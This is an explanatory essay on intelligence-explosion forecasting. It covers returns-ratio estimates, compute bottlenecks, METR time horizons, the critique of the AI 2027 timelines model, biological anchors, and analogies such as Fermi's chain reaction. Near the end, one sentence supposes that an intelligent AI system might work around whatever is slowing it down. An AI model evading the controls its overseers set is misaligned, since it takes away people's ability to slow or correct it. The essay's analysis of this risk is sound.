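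Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years. It assumes that software research has already been automated, so it doesn't predict when a singularity would happen. Ord's objection also applies, because a singularity would require generation times to fall to zero. The more defensible reading is that, if the assumptions held, growth would become very fast within six years, until something outside the model slowed it down.

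Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat the same question more informally, adding up the returns ratios of the loops. They put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50 percent if AI improved only software, 75 percent if it improved software and chip technology, and 90 percent if it also built the chips and the factories. These rough judgements assume that regulation and other human constraints don't get in the way. The percentages have to rise as loops are added, since an extra loop can only help. But the extra loops are slower, because factories and chip-making machines take years to build, so people would have the most time to respond in the scenario where acceleration is most likely.

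### Estimates of the returns ratio

If AI improves only software, an explosion depends on whether the returns ratio for software is above 1. Researchers estimate this ratio by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This works only if both efficiency and research input have grown fairly steadily.

Sceptics often point out that ideas are getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, who found that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research. This shows that β is above 0, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. By the figures that Thorstad used against Bostrom, research effort on chips doubled a little over four times between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts doubled more than 21 times. The returns ratio was therefore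 about 5, even though Moore's law is one of the best-known cases of ideas getting harder to find.

AI software has a lower ratio. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected estimates from two research groups, Epoch AI and Forethought, and added a new one:

| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
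| Epoch AI | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Epoch AI | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | AI software, based on computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the range for language models, the most relevant field, lies entirely above 1, and these figures may be too low or too high. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out that better software gives AI new abilities as well as making it cheaper to run, so estimates based on efficiency alone are too low. But companies were also buying far more computing power while their staff grew. Counting only staff as the research input overstates the estimate, because some of the gains came from the extra computers. Forethought's estimate tries to adjust for both.

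Tadepalli's calculation shows how much an estimate of the returns ratio can depend on its inputs. The number of staff at leading AI companies grew at a continuous rate of about 0.86 a year, more than doubling annually. Efficiency grew at about 0.92 a year, which gives a returns ratio of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. But the 0.92 pools four estimates ranging from 0.09 to 1.17, which would individually give ratios from 0.1 to 1.4. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, so it may be too strict.

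When the central estimate of the ratio is close to 1, a small error in either growth rate can reverse the conclusion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the ratio to fall below 1 eventually in any field, as researchers use up the possible improvements, so a ratio above 1 today would imply only temporary acceleration.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Models that start from fully automated research leave out the period before it, when AI can do some research tasks but not others. Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks applies to that period. If people must still do a tenth of the work, research can become at most ten times faster.

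In Tadepalli's model, that tenth changes in size over time. The model separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, automated tasks take almost no time and the remaining human tasks set the pace. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks, and total research labour stays limited. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, so there are two returns ratios and the lower one determines the outcome. Some human work always remains, but its share can shrink quickly enough for the limit on speed to keep rising. Thorstad's arithmetic holds only while that share is fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

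Tadepalli measured capability with METR's time horizon, and estimated from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The resulting ratio is 3.45 for capability, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. One can reasonably question whether the remaining work consists of longer versions of the same tasks. Choosing which questions are worth studying may be a different kind of task, and AI might not get better at it at the same rate.

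Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges that the published evidence allows. Efficiency improved fast enough in 56 percent of them and capability in 85 percent, but both did in 49 percent. Tadepalli says that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, since the data are too noisy and too old to support one. The growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together, so measuring it better would reduce that uncertainty the most.

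### Experiments and computing power

The strongest sceptical objection to a software-only explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Experiments use computing power, and an AI company can't quickly multiply its computers by a thousand, even if it can multiply its AI researchers. Tadepalli's model and the simple derivation of p both leave out this constraint.

How much it matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power by thinking harder, for example by designing better experiments or running smaller ones. If σ is below 1, extra researchers are soon waiting for computers. Suppose that labour and computing power start out equally important, and that labour increases while computing power stays the same:

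| Increase in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times the research effort | 32 times | 266 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 times | 1,000 times | about 250,000 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the conditions for a singularity, which depend on σ. If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, as before. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share of the work must exceed β. With λ at 0.75, β at 0.5 and a labour share of one half, the product is 0.375, which is less than 0.5, so the example that reached a singularity in 5.8 years now slows down. If σ is below 1, an explosion needs β to be negative, which would mean that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since an explosion could then happen with a constant number of human researchers.

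A σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but the effect can still be large. If σ is 0.5 and computing power has a weight of one tenth, unlimited labour raises research effort tenfold. The sceptical forecast therefore needs a value for that weight as well as for σ.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. A company that can easily replace people with computers should respond by using far more computing power per employee, and the size of the response indicates σ. In their basic model σ was 2.58, which would make computing power and labour good substitutes and a software-only explosion possible.

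They also tried a model that counts experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. As those runs grow, realistic experiments cost more, and greater efficiency doesn't help because it benefits the experiments and the training runs equally. In that model σ was about zero, which means extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the models.

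Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. In the model with large experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of such experiments never changed, and they admit that the estimate could be badly wrong for that reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. A constant error would not affect the estimates of σ, but a gap this large suggests that nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio was constant. Whitfill and Wu's basic result also depends on how they calculated the price of computing power.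 A different method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold.

Newer work has not settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds mixed evidence on computing power. It concludes from limited data that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow, but whether they do is still unclear. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI evidently thinks AI labour is worth taking computing power away from other research. But the share may have started out tiny, and the statement doesn't show how much further it could grow before a lack of experiments held the company back.

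A related objection is that better algorithms may be of little use without more computing power for training. Tadepalli discusses a study by Hans Gundlach and others, as do Cunningham and colleagues. The study retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. Of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, leaving only about 2.6 from changes that help at any scale. If algorithmic progress has to follow this pattern, even brilliant AI researchers with a fixed number of computers would discover algorithms that they couldn't yet use. Cunningham and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which is that companies looked for algorithms that suited large scale because they expected to have more computers every year. Researchers with fixed computing power might look for different algorithms, and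 nobody has yet had much reason to find out how many of those exist.

### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration without more people or computers. In their model, three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is the returns ratio with computing power counted among the inputs;
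- the response of research effort to more capable AI;
- the response of AI capability to more efficient algorithms.

They put the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and estimated the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5. The product exceeds 1 only if a one-point gain on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

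Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and engineers at the company reported that AI had made them four times as productive. From this, Cunningham and colleagues estimated a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point, though they think the engineers very likely overestimated. If the true gain were twofold, the figure would be 4.4 percent. The effect on total research effort would be smaller still, because human labour is only one of the inputs.

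The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is plausible, but it depends heavily on the return to research. If we replace the return of 1 with Epoch AI's central estimate for language models, 1.89, the threshold falls to about 8 percent and the recent figure is just above it. With the estimate for computer chess, the threshold rises to more than 18 percent.

An average also doesn't show whether the rate is rising. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response of research effort to rise as AI improves, since early language models did not help researchers at all. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9 percent a point, but over the last four points it would be 19 percent, above the 15 percent threshold.

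## Does the result come from the data or from the assumptions?

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, predicted in the journal *Science* that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years and fitted a curve to them:

population = 179 billion ÷ (years left before the date)^0.99

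Because the power is almost 1, the curve is very nearly a hyperbola, and the population doubles each time the number of years left halves. This corresponds to an exponent p of about 2 in the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p. The curve typically differed from the estimates by only 7 percent. Von Foerster and colleagues had reason to expect such growth because people can cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature. Fruit flies in a bottle, by contrast, compete for food, so crowding slows their growth.

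The forecast did well for three decades. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s it was closer than many demographers' projections. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, actual population was still above the forecast at the halfway point in 1994. After that, the forecast rose much faster than population did. It gives 10.9 billion people for 2010, when there were about 7 billion, and nearly 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. World population is now about 8.3 billion, according to 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, a Slovenian news report.

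The growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out, and nothing in the data up to 1958 showed that it would. As a kind of test against history, von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The test showed only that the pattern had held so far, although the increasing precision can make it look like a law of nature. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, thinks the mistake was to treat temporary demographic changes as a universal law.

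Part of the failure was predictable. On this curve the doubling time is always about half the time left, so by May 2025 the population would have had to double every nine months, the length of a pregnancy. A human generation takes decades, so Ord's theorem about generation times ruled out the singularity from the start. Von Foerster probably knew this. The predicted date would have been his 115th birthday, and *Time* magazine reported that he was dramatising the dangers of rapid population growth.

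The failure is weaker evidence against hyperbolic forecasts in general. Tiroler Tageszeitung also quotes the demographer Dalkhat Ediev, who finds that the curve fits the data from 1600 to the middle of the twentieth century extraordinarily well. Anyone who had rejected accelerating growth in 1700 because it couldn't last would have been wrong for about 250 years. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributes the end of the acceleration to a broken feedback loop. More people had produced more technology, which had supported more people, until population growth slowed. AI might restart the loop, because a company can turn money into AI researchers. A forecast of an AI singularity would therefore fail in the same way only if a link in its own loop broke, for example because there wasn't enough computing power for experiments.

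### The time horizon

AI forecasters have far less history to work with, and many extrapolate METR's time horizon. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR records how long people with relevant expertise take to do each task, then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits an S-shaped curve to each system's results to estimate its chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the length is the time people take.

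METR reported in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's revision of its tasks for 2026, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

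These figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. The update added tasks that require judgement, and AI did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

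Horizons on real work are also much shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from company data that AI completes tasks of nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 percent success. Estimates based on METR's test were 41 and 33 times as long. The gap is similar at 50 percent success. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a success rate of 46 percent for those tasks in October 2026, so the 50 percent point was probably around two hours, not a week.

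The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is constant. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would trail the test by a year and a half at the current pace. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would delay a forecast much more. But the company figures are rising quickly too. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent between March and October.

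### The super-exponential curve behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 with a timelines model, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. In June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which this account follows.

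The simpler of the model's two methods started from an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland thought ten years. Each gave about 40 percent to steady doubling and about 40 percent to a super-exponential curve, on which every doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. If t is the number of months since the start, that curve is

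horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The doubling times of 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on add up to 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. Suppose that a working month has 167 hours, and leave out the extra speed-up that the model added for AI's help with research:

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
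| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

Making the starting value 60 billion times lower delays Jurkovic's threshold by more than 13 years on the steady-doubling curve but by only 15 months on the other curve. A Reddit user tried a starting value of 15 nanoseconds in the full model, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. The median was 2035, presumably because the lower start delayed the simulations with steady doubling.

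As titotal acknowledges, this doesn't make the curve wrong. In any growth equation with a singularity, the date depends on the growth rate and the exponent, and the level matters only through them. But it shows which inputs determined the date. The 45 months are 4.5 divided by 0.1, and the model treated the 10 percent as certain. At 15 percent, Lifland's threshold arrives after 28 months, at 5 percent after 51, and at zero after 73.

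The model's documentation gave four reasons for expecting super-exponential growth. One was that companies now release new systems sooner after building them, but titotal showed that this would make past progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove it. Another was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. That may be true, but titotal replied that AI learns from examples, which are scarcer for long tasks. A third was that horizons doubled faster in 2024 and 2025, but this rested on a few data points and might have been a one-off gain. The last was that a superhuman AI might have an infinite horizon, though Lifland and Jurkovic doubted whether METR's definition allows one. The list left out AI's help with research, the best-known reason for acceleration, because the model applied it separately to every curve.

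To show how little the data settled, titotal fitted two super-exponential curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a few months. titotal then drew six curves, endorsing none of them, that a forecaster could defend with a plausible story about which points to ignore:

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
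|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve, with AI's help | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Doublings that speed up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at 10 hours | never | never |

Later measurements have ruled out some of these curves. The 50 percent horizon was about a week in November 2026, and the 80 percent horizon can't be longer than that, so the two fastest curves were too high. METR's long-run trend was too slow. Extended from 50 minutes in early 2025, it would have given a 50 percent horizon of only about six hours by autumn 2026. Steady doubling at the faster pace has fit best so far, but the comparison is approximate because METR has changed its set of tasks.

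### The authors' reply and the moving dates

Lifland checked a draft of the critique, accepted several points and disagreed about method. The version he released in June 2025 gave a range for the 10 percent and moved its median for a superhuman coder to 2030. But titotal thought most of the objections still applied. The new version gave about a 90 percent chance that growth would eventually become super-exponential, with little new reason to expect this.

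Kokotajlo replied that the story and the model had developed side by side. He said the team had used the model mostly to check the story and had given it perhaps 5 percent as much effort, though they would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. This means that refuting the model damages the scenario less than readers might suppose, and that the scenario's date came largely from the team's judgement, which the charts and code did not make obvious.

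A more general defence is that everyone who plans for AI relies on some forecast, and other people can correct a forecast once it is written down. The critique supports this defence, since titotal could try 15 nanoseconds in the model only because it had been published. titotal accepts rough models as an exercise but objects to people treating them as rigorous research and basing life decisions on them. Both positions seem right, because publishing a model makes its errors easier to find but doesn't make its date more probable until somebody has looked for them.

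The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025 and has revised its forecasts several times since. The new milestone, the "automated coder", is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The dates for 2026 in this table come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) and from Lifland and colleagues:

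| Forecast made in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | superhuman coder | December 2028 (model's median) |
| June 2025 | superhuman coder | 2030 (model's median) |
| December 2025 | automated coder | Lifland early 2032, Kokotajlo late 2029 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | Lifland mid-2030, Kokotajlo mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | all of them, probably 2027 |

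The last milestone is harder than the others, so the forecasts moved about three years later and then more than four years earlier. Changing a forecast after new evidence is reasonable, but some of these changes came from rebuilding the model. The December 2025 version had 33 parameters, and one still dominated the result. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that this parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon gets, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) lists this among the "huge weaknesses" of their method, along with uncertainty about whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

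In November they tried several methods. Keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate of AI's effect on progress at Anthropic gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Several of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR would not have been surprised if progress there were anything from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. Outsiders can't narrow that range because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

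### Biological anchors

In 2020, before the time horizon existed, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy made a forecast that depended on a few uncertain inputs. Her report estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation the training would take by comparing it with biological processes, which she called anchors. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs roughly 10^24 while a person grows up. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history may have performed about 10^41. Her other anchors, most of them based on training an artificial network about as large as a brain, lay in between.

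Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them with forecasts of computer prices, better algorithms and spending. Her median was about 2050, and she thought other reasonable inputs could move it to about 2040 or 2080. The choice of anchor matters most, because the highest, all of evolution, involves 10^17 times as much computation as the lowest, a childhood. If the computation a developer can afford grew tenfold every two years, switching from the lowest to the highest would delay the date by 34 years. No experiment showed which anchor was right, so Cotra chose the weights by judgement.

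In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had lowered the bar. AI that could automate AI research might be enough, and such a system might need training only on short tasks, which made the anchors that require less computation more plausible. Her assumption about algorithmic progress was probably far too cautious. She had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, but Cunningham and colleagues use a figure in which efficiency has roughly tripled every year. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation needed by a factor of 16, while tripling efficiency every year reduces it by a factor of about 59,000.

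Cotra now works at METR. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also thinks the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

### Tests that a reader can run

The 15-nanosecond trial works on any model with public code or a short formula. If an absurd starting value barely changes the forecast, the forecast comes from the shape of the curve, and the forecaster has to defend that shape. The next step is to replace the curve with another that fits the same data about as well. If the two curves give very different dates, the data don't determine which date is right.

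Readers can also vary the inputs, but the range must be wide enough to matter. The second method in the *AI 2027* model assumed that AI's scores on a set of research tasks would level off at 2.0, with 1.5 representing the best human performance. Lifland and Jurkovic tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and found little change. As titotal points out, all those ceilings are above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached the human level. Varying the ceiling also had little effect on the forecast because the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves.

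Changing one input at a time shows which assumption the forecast depends on most. The August 2026 method is simple enough to do this by hand. It tracks the speed-up that AI gives programmers, minus one. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months for the tracked quantity, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

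| Input changed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Speed-up needed is 32, not 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months, not 5 | November 2027 |
| Present speed-up is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | September 2027 |
| Present speed-up is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | spring 2030 |

The present speed-up matters most and the speed-up needed hardly matters, so a reader with limited time would do best to check how much faster programmers really work today. Sometimes the result depends on a combination of inputs. METR's simpler model has eight parameters and gives a median of 2032 for near-complete automation of AI research. Only two of the parameters matter much: how quickly new improvements get harder to find, and how far AI has to improve to automate more of the work. The date moves to 2036 or later only if both take pessimistic values.

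Sensitivity analysis also helps dismiss objections. METR (2026) found that leaving out the effect of tasks longer than eight hours would lower 50 percent time horizons by 10 to 15 percent, which is less than a month's growth at the present pace.

Back-testing means fitting a model to older data and checking it against what came later, or running it backwards. titotal ran the *AI 2027* model backwards and found that it implied AI research was already 66 percent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's help over that period was 3 to 30 percent. A back-test can expose an error, but passing one proves less. Von Foerster's curve did well for three decades before it failed. METR considers it infeasible to back-test its simpler model, because the model is about AI automating AI research and hardly any of that happened before 2025.

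Sceptical forecasts need the same scrutiny. A curve that levels off is as much an assumption as one that goes to infinity, and the data rarely show where the ceiling is until growth has clearly slowed. When titotal fitted a curve that levels off to the research-task scores, AI appeared to have almost reached its limit already, which titotal did not believe either. titotal declines to offer a rival timeline but is confident that a software-only singularity won't work. Justifying that confidence would require evidence that the returns ratio is reliably below 1 or that scarce experiments firmly limit progress, and the published estimates establish neither.

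## When is an analogy or a past pattern evidence?

METR's time horizons go back only to 2019, which is too short a record to show what curve AI progress will follow. Forecasters therefore often turn to other things that grew quickly, such as human intelligence, nuclear reactions and the world economy. When we argue from analogy, we infer that because a new case shares some features with a known one, it also shares a further feature.

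Benjamin Franklin argued by analogy in 1749. He listed twelve features that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Pointed rods attracted the laboratory electricity, so he thought they would probably attract lightning too, and he called for an experiment to test this.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, nobody has found an acceptable rule for such arguments, and counting similarities doesn't work. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "has the same length as", said of lines. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of one length to do so. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three requirements:

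1. The two cases share observable features.
2. In the known case, those features cause the one we want to infer, and we have no compelling reason to deny that they could do the same in the new case.
3. Nobody has shown that the new case lacks something essential to the known one.

These requirements exclude some good arguments. Analogies in mathematics depend on shared structure rather than observable features, and Franklin knew of no causal link between his twelve features and the attraction to points. Which features count as essential also depends on the question. Paul Bartha's 2010 account has two conditions. First, the known case must contain a clear connection, such as a cause, a strong correlation or a proof, between the shared features and the one we want to infer. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to block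 it.

Differences between the two cases need weighing because some of them strengthen the analogy. Researchers have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it was less like Antarctica than it is today. But cold hinders life, so the analogy supports life on ancient Mars more strongly than life on present-day Mars. An analogy may also show only that an idea is worth testing, as Franklin's did, without showing how probable it is.

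### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) uses human evolution to argue that gains in intelligence need not become steeply harder. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took roughly two million years, and the next step, to *Homo sapiens*, took no longer. If each large gain had needed ten times as much evolution as the last, the second step would have taken about twenty million years. Yudkowsky admits that this argument is "incredibly oversimplified", but it is a good reply to the claim that returns must collapse around the human level.

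Years of evolution are a weak measure of the effort that went into intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that natural selection doesn't select for intelligence alone, because larger brains use more energy and can slow maturation. If our ancestors took up a way of life in which intelligence was more useful, selection for it became stronger, and intelligence could have increased quickly even if it was hard to improve.

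Critics can also object that much of the gap between humans and apes comes from culture, since people raised without language or schooling don't design rockets. Developers already train AI systems on a large share of recorded human culture, so they can't make the same leap by acquiring it.

Yudkowsky stresses that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could use its discoveries to improve its own software and hardware. This is a fair point, but it also means that human evolution contains no example of this feedback loop, since natural selection did not get better at improving brains as brains became more intelligent. The analogy is therefore evidence about how hard improvements are near the human level, but only weak evidence about what happens when a system can improve itself.

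### Why every observer finds that intelligence evolved

Chalmers used evolution to support a broader claim, that engineers can match what a blind process produced. Shulman and Bostrom object that this overlooks an observation selection effect, the distortion that arises when some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who asks how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did.

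How much the fact of our existence then tells us depends on an unsettled dispute in philosophy. Suppose that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You know this, and you learn that your room is among the first ten. There are two leading ways to reason:

- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people created. All of them would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1 percent after tails, so the probability of heads is about 99 percent.
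- Under the self-indication assumption, you also count your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more people in them. That makes tails a hundred times as likely before you learn your room number. The two factors cancel, and the probability of heads is 50 percent.

If we reason about planets using self-sampling alone, the fact that humans evolved doesn't show whether intelligence is easy or hard to produce. Adding self-indication multiplies the odds of easy over hard evolution by 10^1000. No realistic evidence from biology could outweigh that factor, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will find this objectionable.

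Some evidence still counts under self-sampling, because observers must find intelligence in their own line of descent but need not find it elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. This suggests that getting from a worm to a tool-using animal is not extraordinarily hard. The origin of nervous systems, which evolved only once, or the step from crow-like to human intelligence could still have required extreme luck.

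The selection effect also weakens the highest of Cotra's biological anchors, the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. If intelligence usually needs many planets' worth of trials, copying evolution would take far more than one planet's worth of computation. But whether engineers can build intelligent machines at all has become a less pressing question since 2012, and AI systems that do a week of professional work are more direct evidence on it than the fossil record.

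### The chain reaction

In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago produced the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. The number k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation that each neutron leads to.

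The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, and each time the neutron level rose and then settled. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before the team shut the pile down. During that time k was only 1.0006.

This case is most useful as a warning against extrapolation. Anyone relying on the earlier readings would have expected the neutron level to settle again, but Fermi understood the mechanism and had calculated which layer of bricks would make the pile self-sustaining. Similarly, even if earlier gains from AI-assisted research petered out, that is not enough to show that later ones will.

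The pile also shows why the time per generation matters. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons came from slower decays, and the reaction needed them to keep going. If k had been 1.0006 without those delayed neutrons, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did.

Yudkowsky uses the pile to explain the idea of a threshold and states in a note that he intends no argument by analogy. This is wise, because the mathematics carries over only in part:

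| | Chain reaction | AI software research done entirely by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | k = 1 | returns ratio r = 1 |
| Below the threshold | each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last | AI still improves, but its percentage growth rate falls |
| Above the threshold | exponential growth at a steady rate | growth at an ever higher percentage rate |
| What people knew beforehand | Fermi had calculated the critical layer | estimates of r run from 0.4 to 3.6 |

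Later neutrons split atoms as well as earlier ones, so k hardly changes as neutrons multiply, whereas the returns ratio can fall as the easy discoveries run out. AI is also harder to control than the pile because, as Yudkowsky notes, an intelligent system might work around whatever was slowing it down, while uranium bricks don't try to push the control rod back out.

### Games

Computers took about thirty years to get from amateur chess to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2017, DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero only the rules of chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Within 24 hours of training, it played all three at a superhuman level. This is strong evidence that progress doesn't have to stop, or even slow down, at human ability.

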